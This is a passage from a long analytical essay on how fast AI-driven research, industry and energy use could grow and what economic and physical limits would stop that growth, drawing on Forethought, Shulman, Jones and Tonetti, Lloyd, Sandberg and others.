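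Hall tried a version of this in which 30,000 researchers hand their jobs and salaries to 30,000 AIs. With chips and software both improving at the rate of Moore's law, the AIs' output grows to that of about 5 billion people in a decade, or roughly 3.3-fold a year. He called this an upper bound. The effective compute behind leading training runs has recently grown more than tenfold a year, largely because companies kept increasing their spending, while Hall assumed spending stayed fixed at the researchers' salaries.

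The argument for trade also requires that someone is willing to sell their improvements. Yudkowsky gives an extreme case, which he doesn't consider plausible, of a trick that produces superintelligence and molecular factories five seconds after an AI discovers it. Even if a rival offered a billion dollars for the trick within the first second, the AI would gain far more by keeping it secret for the remaining four. Slower gains could also be hard to sell if each AI's code is too different for others to use the improvements.

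This suggests that an AI would buy standard goods such as chips and make its most valuable software itself, as Hoffman assumes. If good software were also for sale, an AI might do no research on itself. It would do whatever work paid best and divide its income between software and hardware according to α and β.

Trade also requires skills that customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and they show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. In Hoffman's terms, an AI strong only in the narrow abilities would have a high b and a low c. If b were ten times c in the overhang example, the pure software phase would continue until S reached 1,000. If an AI has broad abilities, improving it brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power for training. If those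 links are strong enough, progress can accelerate without any improvement in algorithms.

### Switching to final use

So far the AI has reinvested everything left after its running costs. Hoffman notes that if it reinvests only part of its resources, that part should still be divided in the same way. How much to reinvest is a separate question, which economists have studied for decades as the problem of optimal growth. In *Solution Existence Theorems for Finite Horizon Optimal Economic Growth Problems* (2020), for example, a planner chooses at each moment what fraction of output to save, and the payoff comes from consumption, which for an AI corresponds to final use.

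The best plan depends on whether payoffs are linear, meaning that the millionth unit of final use is worth as much as the first. Suppose an AI with linear payoffs owns machines that produce half their own value each year. It can turn the output into more machines or into final use, and everything ends after ten years. A machine takes two years to produce its own value, so a new one is worth building only if more than two years remain. The AI should therefore reinvest all its output for eight years and then put all of it into final use. Its total final use is then worth about 55 times its original machines. The total would be about 50 times if it switched a year early, 45 if it switched a year late, and 5 if it never reinvested.

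Economists call this a bang-bang policy, because reinvestment jumps from one extreme to the other. Partial reinvestment is never best in this example, except possibly at the moment of switching. With linear payoffs, whether a machine produces more value than it costs doesn't depend on how much the AI is already spending.

If investment isn't productive enough, the investment phase disappears. Huong, Kaya and Yen (2023), in *Solution to an Open Question about Optimal Economic Growth Models*, study a productivity barrier equal to the growth rate of the labour force plus the interest rate. In the simplest case, where output is proportional to capital, an economy below the barrier should consume everything from the beginning, since no investment would pay for itself. They proved that an economy exactly at the barrier should follow the same plan.

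Without a deadline, linear payoffs can lead to endless delay. If the return on machines always exceeds the AI's discount rate, a later switch is always better, but never switching would yield nothing, so no best plan exists. Diminishing returns to the machines can solve this. Kamihigashi and Roy (2004), in *Dynamic Optimization with a Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Technology*, analyse linear payoffs in a model that allows very irregular production, including sudden jumps in output. The best path either runs the stock down towards zero or reaches a steady level in finite time. At a positive steady level, the AI would replace worn-out machines and put the remaining output into final use.

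With diminishing payoffs, the first unit of final use is worth more than later ones, so the AI has reason to start some final use early. Suppose the machines still produce half their value each year, there is no deadline, and the AI discounts the future by 10% a year. If the payoff is the logarithm of final use, the best plan is to devote 20% of output to final use and reinvest 80% from the first day. If payoffs diminish twice as fast (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the share for final use rises to 60%. In both cases, final use and investment grow together rather than in separate phases. The planner in *GATE* makes this kind of choice on behalf of households, dividing output between consumption, chips, research and other equipment.

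People's payoffs clearly diminish. Most families, for example, value a second house less than the first. An AI's payoffs might not diminish if it valued every additional copy of something equally. But even then, the abrupt switch would be from investment to final use. Until that switch, an AI that had worked through any overhang would still improve its software and buy hardware at the same time, unless one was no longer worth the effort.

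An uncertain deadline can also make the switch more gradual. Biologists have used the same mathematics for insect colonies that live for one summer. In the classic model, a colony should raise only workers until a certain day, then only the males and queens that will reproduce. Some species raise both groups at once, and the usual explanation is that a colony can't know when the season will end. An AI that might lose its machines at any time would have a similar reason to begin final use early.

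## How fast could physical industry expand after an intelligence explosion?

The investment models assume an AI can buy hardware at a given price. That assumption is reasonable for a company adding another data centre, but an AI or owner that wanted a thousand times as many chips would need more mines, factories and power stations than the world has. Growth would then depend on how quickly industry can use its existing capacity to build more.

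In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar try to estimate how fast physical industry could expand. They divide this expansion into three stages. People first work under the direction of AI, then robots build more robots and factories without human labour, and finally very small machines copy themselves within days or weeks. They expect the expansion to start later than the intelligence explosion, mainly because physical work is harder to automate, and to be slower at first.

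### Human hands under AI direction

At first, there would be few robots but many people available to work. In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman told Dwarkesh Patel that even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. AI could take over that part. An untrained worker, including an office worker whose job had disappeared, could wear a headset with a camera and microphone while the AI explained each movement.

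Forethought estimates that using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Coaching might double each worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning might triple firms' output, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers moving into manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

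The gains probably overlap, as top firms may owe part of their lead to better workers and equipment. Output also couldn't rise tenfold without much more material and energy. The gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. It matters mainly because it could produce the first large wave of robots.

Shulman suggested to Patel that car factories could make robots. The robot industry produces hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while the car industry produces more than 60 million cars. He estimated that those cars weigh as much as a billion human-sized robots. At about 1.5 tonnes per car, each robot could weigh 90 kilograms, so the estimate is reasonable in terms of weight. But robot hands are expensive, and manufacturers make them only in small numbers. Shulman cites as a precedent the American conversion to military production in the Second World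 War, which took several years.

### A first doubling in about a year

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The network of factories has to be able to make every part and machine it contains, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the first doubling without human labour would take about a year, given today's physical technology and unlimited AI workers to run it.

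The first method asks how quickly existing factories could produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought divides 5.4 by 2.6 to get about two years. It expects AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten this to between six months and a year. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but Forethought thinks running the factories day and night would more than make up for that.

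The essay prints both figures in billions of dollars, but they must be trillions. Opportimes (2026), a trade news site, quotes Commerce Department data putting manufacturing value added at $2.65 trillion in 2022, and Thomas, in *U.S. Production*, gives $2.9 trillion for 2025. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $579 billion of fixed assets in 2022 for hotels and other accommodation alone, so manufacturing can't have had only $5.4 billion. A figure of $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 16% of all private capital except housing, which FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts at $33.7 trillion. Both figures are off by the same factor, so the answer is still two years.

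A bigger problem is that manufacturing capital excludes the power stations, mines and transport that a self-sufficient machine economy would also need. If factories had to reproduce the whole $33.7 trillion of capital, the same method would give nearly 13 years. That estimate is too pessimistic, because robots don't need hotels or shops and the construction industry would build many of the buildings. The true figure is probably in between, before counting any gains from better management.

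Forethought's second method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself:

doubling time = cost of a robot / value of its work per year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night would work three times as many hours, and skilled AI control might double its output per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

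However, today's prices spread the cost of a factory over many years. If a factory normally pays for itself over ten years but the stock of robots has to double in one, that year's robots must cover about ten times the usual share of the cost. Building the factory in weeks instead of a year or two would raise the cost further. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves this to a year or less, assuming that half of a robot's cost is pay for human mental work that AI could do.

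Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the first. Its summary table inverts both ratios, but the worked examples use them correctly. The two methods aren't fully independent, since both rely on today's prices and similar guesses about AI management. In one place the essay gives the first doubling time as "a few years", which may be the safer figure.

### Twenty-seven doublings in six years

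If robot technology never improved, the number of robots would keep doubling once a year. But manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make things as they make more of them, a pattern known as an experience curve. If everything in the network cost half as much to make, the same network could produce twice as much in the same time, and the doubling time would halve.

Forethought has no reliable data on robots, so it looks at other industries. Costs halve after about three doublings of production across the whole economy, after one to ten in chemicals, and after two to ten in energy. Computer chip costs halve after only 0.2 doublings, far below the normal range. Forethought expects robot costs to halve after one to five doublings.

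Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. Twenty-seven doublings make nine groups of three, so the total time is:

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/256) = 5.99 years

There would then be 134 million times as many robots as at the start, and the last doublings would take about a day and a half each. The growth rate doubles whenever the number of robots rises eightfold, which means the growth exponent φ is 4/3, and in this model the number of robots goes to infinity after six years.

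The experience curve carries this result. With the same first doubling time, changing only the curve gives:

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time for 27 doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years |
| 3 | 6 years |
| 5 | 9.8 years |
| 10 | 16.8 years |
| It never halves | 27 years |

The total time depends much more on the first doubling time than on the extreme speeds near the end. If the curve needed three doublings but no doubling could take less than three months, the total would still be under ten years. Starting with a doubling time of three years instead of one would triple the total, from six years to eighteen.

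The main reason for doubt is that most experience curves describe single products or industries, whereas here costs must fall across the whole network. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment could hold back everything else if it has no substitute and gets cheaper only slowly. Past industries also took years to double, which gave engineers time to study what they had built. AI engineers might learn more from each doubling than people did, but if production doubled every few days, they would hardly have time to build an improved factory before the next doubling.

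Doublings that fast would probably require the third stage, when most machines are very small. Small things can build themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and so can absorb materials more quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought uses these examples to set an upper bound on the speed of growth, but they show only that such speeds are possible, and machines might be faster.

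Machines might also multiply more slowly than fruit flies, because they would have to make computer chips and rebuild the industry that produces them, which fruit flies can't do. Shulman points out to Patel that bacteria double fastest only in ideal conditions with plentiful food, which something has to provide. The third stage is therefore much more speculative than the second, which mostly requires robots to do work that people already do.

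### Copying workers instead of improving them

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that industry could expand enormously even if AI never became much more capable than the best human workers. Today, a country that keeps building factories eventually runs short of workers, so each extra factory is worth less. If machines do all the work, industry can produce its own workers. Doubling the factories, robots and AI systems together should then roughly double output.

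He compares Japan with Singapore. Japan has the larger economy because it has many more people doing similar kinds of work, and they don't need to be cleverer for this to be true. He accepts that extra intelligence may bring little benefit in some fields. Even an economy a trillion times larger might extend local weather forecasts by only about a week, because weather is chaotic. But that economy would still have a vast number of machines, so resource acquisition could continue long after software had reached its limits.

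Shulman argues that the copying could be fast. He starts with the H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000 and that he considers roughly equal to a human brain in computing power. If it could do the work of a professional paid $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous work. Expanding chip factories quickly would raise the price, but even at 29 times the price, the chip would earn it back within a year. For energy, he cites studies in which some solar panels in sunny places generate the energy used to make them in about eight months. He thinks better technology could eventually cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

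The chip calculation holds only while human wages stay high. Once billions of AI workers competed for the same jobs, an hour of their work would be worth far less than $100. Shulman told Patel that financial and physical returns would diverge for this sort of reason, and that the physical ones matter more. The solar estimate is therefore better evidence for repeated doublings, although it too leaves out most of the energy needed to build new panel factories quickly.

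Shulman also estimates how far the expansion could go on Earth. Capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches it would provide about a million watts per person, several hundred times what people use now. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines were as efficient as biology, each person's share could power either AI equivalent to 50,000 human brains or 10,000 human-sized robots.

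Waste heat sets the limit in this estimate. Nuclear power could supply more energy than solar panels, but nearly all of it would end up as heat that the Earth has to radiate into space. With enough reactors, the oceans would eventually boil. Shulman expects this limit to push energy-intensive industries such as computing off the planet.

### Tasks that resist automation

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies many models of AI research, expects much slower growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that production is like a chain whose strength depends on its weakest links. Computers can do some calculations extremely fast, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing. Growth can be rapid only once nearly all the weak links are automated, which delays the largest gains.

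Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

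(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use a σ (the elasticity of substitution between tasks) of 0.3. If AI became infinitely good at mental work worth a third of GDP, the formula implies that output would rise by only 19% (they report 18%). With 95% of the economy automated in this way, output would rise to about 3.6 times its original level. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

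In their simulations of the future, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving as they have in American business generally. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Modeled income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some weak links are permanent, meaning that people always have to do some essential tasks. Temporary weak links only delay the explosion.

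The data behind these simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated, and call this measurement "heroic". In their main results, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Epoch AI's *GATE* model produces much faster growth, even though it also makes tasks depend on one another. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do 50% to 70%. Growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, even if investors are uncertain, research is underfunded and displaced workers do not move to other tasks.

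Part of the difference comes from σ. The default setting in *GATE* corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. *GATE* applies it only to labour tasks, but putting it into Jones and Tonetti's formula gives an idea of how much it matters:

| Share of costs automated | Output with σ = 0.3 | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | about 100 times |
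| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | about 1,200 times |

Small differences in σ hardly matter at first but matter a lot once few tasks remain unautomated. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that if the part of the economy that AI couldn't improve grew from 1% to 99%, people would probably be at least a hundred times richer by then. That matches the formula when σ is 0.5, but when σ is 0.3 the formula gives only a sevenfold gain.

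The models also differ on investment, which Jones and Tonetti fix at 20% of GDP, while the planner in *GATE* can invest as much as seems worthwhile. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, whereas the largest real plans they mention came to $500 billion. They consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. *GATE* also assumes that AI can replace any worker without needing a robot, and it doesn't distinguish manual from mental work, so it can't show how long robots would take to replace manual workers.

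Outside economics, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects earlier automation than Jones does. It puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by then, somewhat above the figure in the March 2026 paper.

But GDP and industrial capacity are different things. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten, caring for a patient with dementia and playing professional sport. If these tasks still needed people, they could hold down GDP without stopping robots from building solar panels. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to work that factories need. The weak-links argument against an industrial explosion is strongest when machines can't do a task, such as repairing equipment or opening a mine, that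 is needed to make more machines.

### Building time and permission

Some physical processes take a fixed time however many workers are available. Shulman acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that if every factory needed a crystal that took a certain number of days to grow, the growing time would limit how quickly industry could double. But he hasn't found a process that would rule out fast growth, and he thinks researchers could save a lot of time by running experiments in parallel and using more sophisticated simulations.

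Chip factories are a harder case because they take years to build. Shulman attributes much of the delay to business conditions. Companies such as TSMC expand cautiously because demand might fall, and they struggle to find and train skilled staff. Near-certain demand and unlimited AI engineers would remove both problems. Forethought adds that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. But those industries got their materials, machines and power from a much larger economy, which isn't possible when the entire economy has to double.

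People might also refuse to allow the construction. Rich countries already restrict new homes and power stations, and safety rules have made nuclear power too expensive in many places. Shulman replies that this would prevent the expansion only if nearly every country refused. A country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow construction and become far richer than its neighbours, which would then feel pressure to follow. Military rivals would have even stronger reasons not to fall behind, because a machine economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year, and nuclear power never gave one country that kind of advantage over the rest.

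This reply is more convincing for the later stages than for the start. A country that welcomed robot factories would still have to import equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could slow the first doublings by restricting exports. Shulman has reasonable hope that major powers would agree to stay below the maximum speed, perhaps letting the economy double every year instead of every month. With a limit of one doubling a year, the 27 doublings in the experience-curve calculation would take 27 years instead of six.

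### Robots and electricity

Robots can now do some factory work, but far from all of it. Companies such as Google DeepMind develop AI models for controlling robots, and Mercedes-Benz has piloted humanoid robots for handling parts. But in May 2025, Forethought estimated that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made. It also notes that data on physical tasks are expensive to collect, whereas office work produces many documents and notes that AI can learn from.

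The first robot factories would need robots for repetitive jobs such as handling parts. A factory that could copy itself would also need them for repairs, construction and the unusual jobs that people handle when something goes wrong.

Electricity supply for AI is also growing much more slowly than an industrial explosion would require. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly double the 2024 level. *GATE* doesn't model electricity supply explicitly. Epoch AI thinks that adding it, along with limits on chip manufacturing and infrastructure, could substantially change the model's results.

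The projection for 2030 averages about 108 billion watts, and Shulman's energy budget for the whole Earth is roughly 90,000 times as large. Closing that gap would take 16 to 17 years at one doubling a year, or 80 to 100 years at the pace the agency projected. AI-directed workers and robots could speed up this growth by building more power stations and chip factories. Grid connections may be harder to speed up where permits or local opposition cause the delay.

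## What limits would end growth in intelligence and in resource use?

Permits and grid connections could slow growth for years, but only physics could stop it for good. In Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), another rough research note, the group estimates how far effective compute could rise if nothing else got in the way:

| Source of growth | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Running total |
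|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | 9 more | 32 |

A rise of 32 orders of magnitude would be about six times the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The software figure is the midpoint of a range from 9 to 15, based on the same comparison with human learning that Davidson and Houlden used for their simulation. This midpoint is the most speculative number in the table, while the chip and energy figures depend on much better understood physics.

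### The cost of erasing a bit

The figure for chip technology comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Suppose a computer sets a register to 0 without keeping any record of what was there before. The register could have been in either of two states and is now in only one, so its entropy, a measure of disorder, has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the computer has to release some heat into its surroundings:

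minimum energy per erased bit = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule is therefore enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Chip-makers count arithmetic operations instead of erasures. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so they could improve about 3-million-fold before reaching that limit. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current chip paradigm allows only about a 200-fold improvement.

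The efficiency of current hardware is also uncertain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^12 operations per joule, which would make the possible improvement ten times larger. Efficiency doesn't improve automatically, either. According to the same paper, Nvidia's Rubin chips draw about twice as much power as the previous generation, so they don't do more work per joule on every measure. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits of this kind as conceptual reference points far beyond present hardware, and chip efficiency may well level off long before reaching them.

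In principle, computers could also use less energy than Landauer's limit, because it applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can do any calculation reversibly. Roughly, it keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing information. It would still have to erase some bits to correct errors.

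Reversible computers would also be slow. In one design from the essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, running at 3% of full speed cuts power use to 0.1%. Doing the same work at that speed would take about 33 times as much hardware but only about 3% of the energy. An AI short of energy could therefore use reversible computers to get around Landauer's limit, but it would have to build many more of them.

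### Growth that requires construction

Forethought gets its 14 orders of magnitude for chip production by multiplying three factors. AI chips used about 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when the note appeared, and Forethought assumes this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, and capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply it by roughly another billion.

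The first two factors multiply to 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought rounds this down to 5 and rounds the 6.5 for chip technology down to 6. Without rounding, the totals would be about 24 and 33. The 3,000-fold figure also implies capturing more than the 5–10% of sunlight in Shulman's energy budget for the Earth, where waste heat sets the limit, but the difference is less than one order of magnitude.

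So 14 of the 32 orders of magnitude come from acquiring energy and building chips. An AI that had perfected its software and chip designs would be only a little over halfway to its maximum effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and would have to acquire resources to go further.

The hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity accounts for two of the fourteen orders of magnitude of growth. It doesn't require any new power stations, but it would take electricity away from homes, factories and everything else people use it for. The other twelve orders of magnitude come from new energy.

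### Ceilings on intelligence and on what it can achieve

Nobody knows how much more intelligent an AI would be with 10^32 times as much effective compute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner wouldn't know everything or be able to do everything.
- The available resources may run out. With the best possible algorithms and hardware, an AI in our solar system still has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.
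- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other kind of program could do on the same chips.
- Training data may lack important information, such as context or knowledge that people can't put into words.
- Some flaw in the AI that started the process may stop it earlier than any of these.

Ord concludes that intelligence explosions needn't all end at the same level. Their effects on the demand for resources may also differ, depending on what stops them. If an AI has run out of chips and power, more of both will help directly. If it has reached the limit of silicon or of neural networks, it needs a new idea, and extra hardware helps mainly by letting it run more experiments to find one. If it lacks data, it may need laboratories, sensors and robots, which are physical resources but have little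 to do with computing power.

Even an AI at the upper limit of intelligence would be limited in what it could do. Ord mentions that it would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could still lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. Greater intelligence wouldn't shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years, for example. Better reasoning might reduce the number of trials needed, but it couldn't replace all of them.

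This kind of limit can be severe. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman expected a trillionfold larger economy to extend weather forecasts by a week. Small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially, so each extra day of local forecast takes many times as much computing. A trillion is about 40 doublings, so each doubling of the economy would add about four hours to the forecast.

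He expects a gentler limit in professional work. He says wages roughly double and then quadruple as people go from some high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree. He doubts that a million years of education would multiply wages by 10,000, but thinks 4 to 16 times a typical graduate's productivity is plausible. If he's right, extra intelligence would still be valuable well above the human level, but the gains would be tiny compared with the increase in effective compute.

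### Why a very large mind would be slow

Adding hardware also makes a computer bigger, and no signal can cross it faster than light. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the resulting delay with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

S is the time a signal takes to travel between parts of a system, divided by the time one processing step takes. When S is large, each part goes through many steps while it waits for information from the others. In the human brain, signals travel about a tenth of a metre at 100 metres per second, which takes about a thousandth of a second. A neuron's cycle takes about as long, so S is about 1. For the microprocessors of 1999, S was 0.01 or less.

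The human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in one-tenth of a second. Sandberg takes this distance as the maximum size of a human-like mind that runs at normal speed. A faster mind would have to be smaller. One that thought a million times as fast could extend only 30 metres, so it wouldn't fill a large data centre. By contrast, light takes more than six minutes to cross a swarm of computers orbiting the Sun at Mercury's distance.

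A large mind could cope with delays by dividing its work. In the human brain, fast local processes handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in when needed. Sandberg suggests that a much larger mind could have many more levels, each slower than the one below. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a planet-sized computer could stay synchronised at only about 25 cycles per second, although its parts could run far faster.

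This affects how much intelligence the last orders of magnitude in Forethought's table would add. Computers spread around the Sun could do an enormous amount of thinking in total, but each line of thought would have to stay within a small region or proceed very slowly, so together they might be more like a civilisation than a single mind.

Heat also makes large, fast computers difficult to build. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius but its surface only with the square, so a bigger sphere has less surface from which to radiate each watt. According to the same essay, a solid ball of processors with a power density typical of current ones could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres without active cooling, even if it could run at 3,600 kelvin, where ordinary materials melt. With the power density of a human brain, the maximum would be 2 kilometres. Pumped coolant would allow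 larger computers, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the delays.

Physics also limits the speed of computation itself. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated what the best possible one-kilogram computer could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the minimum is shorter when the system has more energy E:

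maximum operations per second = 2E / (πħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. If all the computer's mass became usable energy, E would be 9 × 10^16 joules and the limit would be about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors wouldn't raise the total, because each one would run more slowly.

Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build this computer. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform at most about 10^40 operations per second.

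An AI would run out of energy long before it reached even that lower limit. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram of ordinary matter would use 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 100 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Lloyd's limits are therefore mostly a reason to think matter itself won't be the constraint. Operations per joule, which Forethought uses, is the more useful measure.

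### Beyond one star

An AI that needed more energy than the Sun provides would have to get it from other stars, and its growth would slow sharply. Vinding (2020), in *The future of growth*, cites calculations in which energy use growing by 2.3% a year would reach the Sun's total output within 1,350 years and the whole galaxy's within 2,500. But the galaxy is 100,000 light years wide, so nothing could reach all its stars by then.

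Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach the Sun's entire output in 1,350 years, after about 44 doublings. If industry doubled every year, as Forethought estimates for the first robot factories, it would reach that level in 44 years. The next doubling would require a second star within a year, but the nearest one is more than four light years away.

From then on, growth depends on how fast the frontier moves. If settlers travel outwards in all directions at a constant speed, the volume of the settled region is proportional to time cubed. The annual growth rate is then 3/t, where t is the number of years since departure. That is 3% after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. Each doubling takes about 26% longer than the last. In the earlier growth equation, φ is 2/3, well below the threshold for exponential growth. Because the Milky Way is a fairly flat disc, growth inside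 it would soon be slower than cubic.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls this limit the "Asimov Limit", the moment when a constant growth rate would require expansion faster than light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes an earlier version by McInnes, who thought that a civilisation reaching the limit would either collapse or deliberately stop growing. But growth could instead slow to the cubic rate.

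Better computers can't postpone the limit for long. The Center on Long-Term Risk's version of *The future of growth* quotes Lloyd's estimate that Moore's law would take 250 years to reach his one-kilogram limit. It also cites the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who calculated that no civilisation could keep doubling its processing power for more than 600 years, even if it colonised space at the speed of light.

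Distant resources would take a long time to reach, but launching probes toward them might take relatively few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The power would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, built with material from Mercury. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Their energy lifts material into space, where machines turn it into more collectors, which send back more energy. If it takes five years to turn each batch of material into working collectors, Mercury is used up in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

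The collecting area would double about 55 times in those 31 years, or once every seven months on average. This is somewhat faster than the first doubling of robots, which Forethought estimates would take about a year, but the seven-month pace depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it weighs 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can already grow into a large structure. Most of the rest of the probe is fuel for slowing down on arrival, so the best launch speed depends on the type of rocket:

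| Rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Energy for all probes (joules) | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | With 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10^29 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10^30 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

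The launch times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power, that the launchers waste half of it, and that nobody uses any for anything else. The 30-gram replicator is the weakest assumption, because nobody has designed one. The 500-tonne figure comes from a detailed 1980 design that used very conservative technology. Launching replicators that heavy would take centuries or millennia, which is still short compared with the journeys, many of which would take billions of years.

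Armstrong and Sandberg describe what known physics allows, and they don't predict that anyone will settle other galaxies. If they are even roughly right, an AI could start doing so with a small share of its home resources. But it couldn't use those galaxies to become more intelligent itself in any reasonable time, so each colony would have to do its own thinking.

### Waiting for a colder universe

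*Against the Empire* (2008) contrasts two models of a mature civilisation. An "Empire-State" keeps expanding, while a "City-State" limits its expansion and concentrates on making the best use of what it has, especially for computing. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković combined the two in the aestivation hypothesis, which they proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). In it, a civilisation expands quickly, secures its resources and then becomes inactive for an extremely long time. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer.) They offered the hypothesis as a possible explanation for why we don't see aliens.

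A civilisation that waits could compute more with the same energy, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit (Landauer's limit) is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of empty space will level off at about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, and one joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Expansion offers a much smaller gain. Spreading at half the speed of light would give a civilisation about 1,900 times as much mass as it could find in a single supercluster of galaxies, and about 85% of that mass would be dark matter, which may be no use for building computers.

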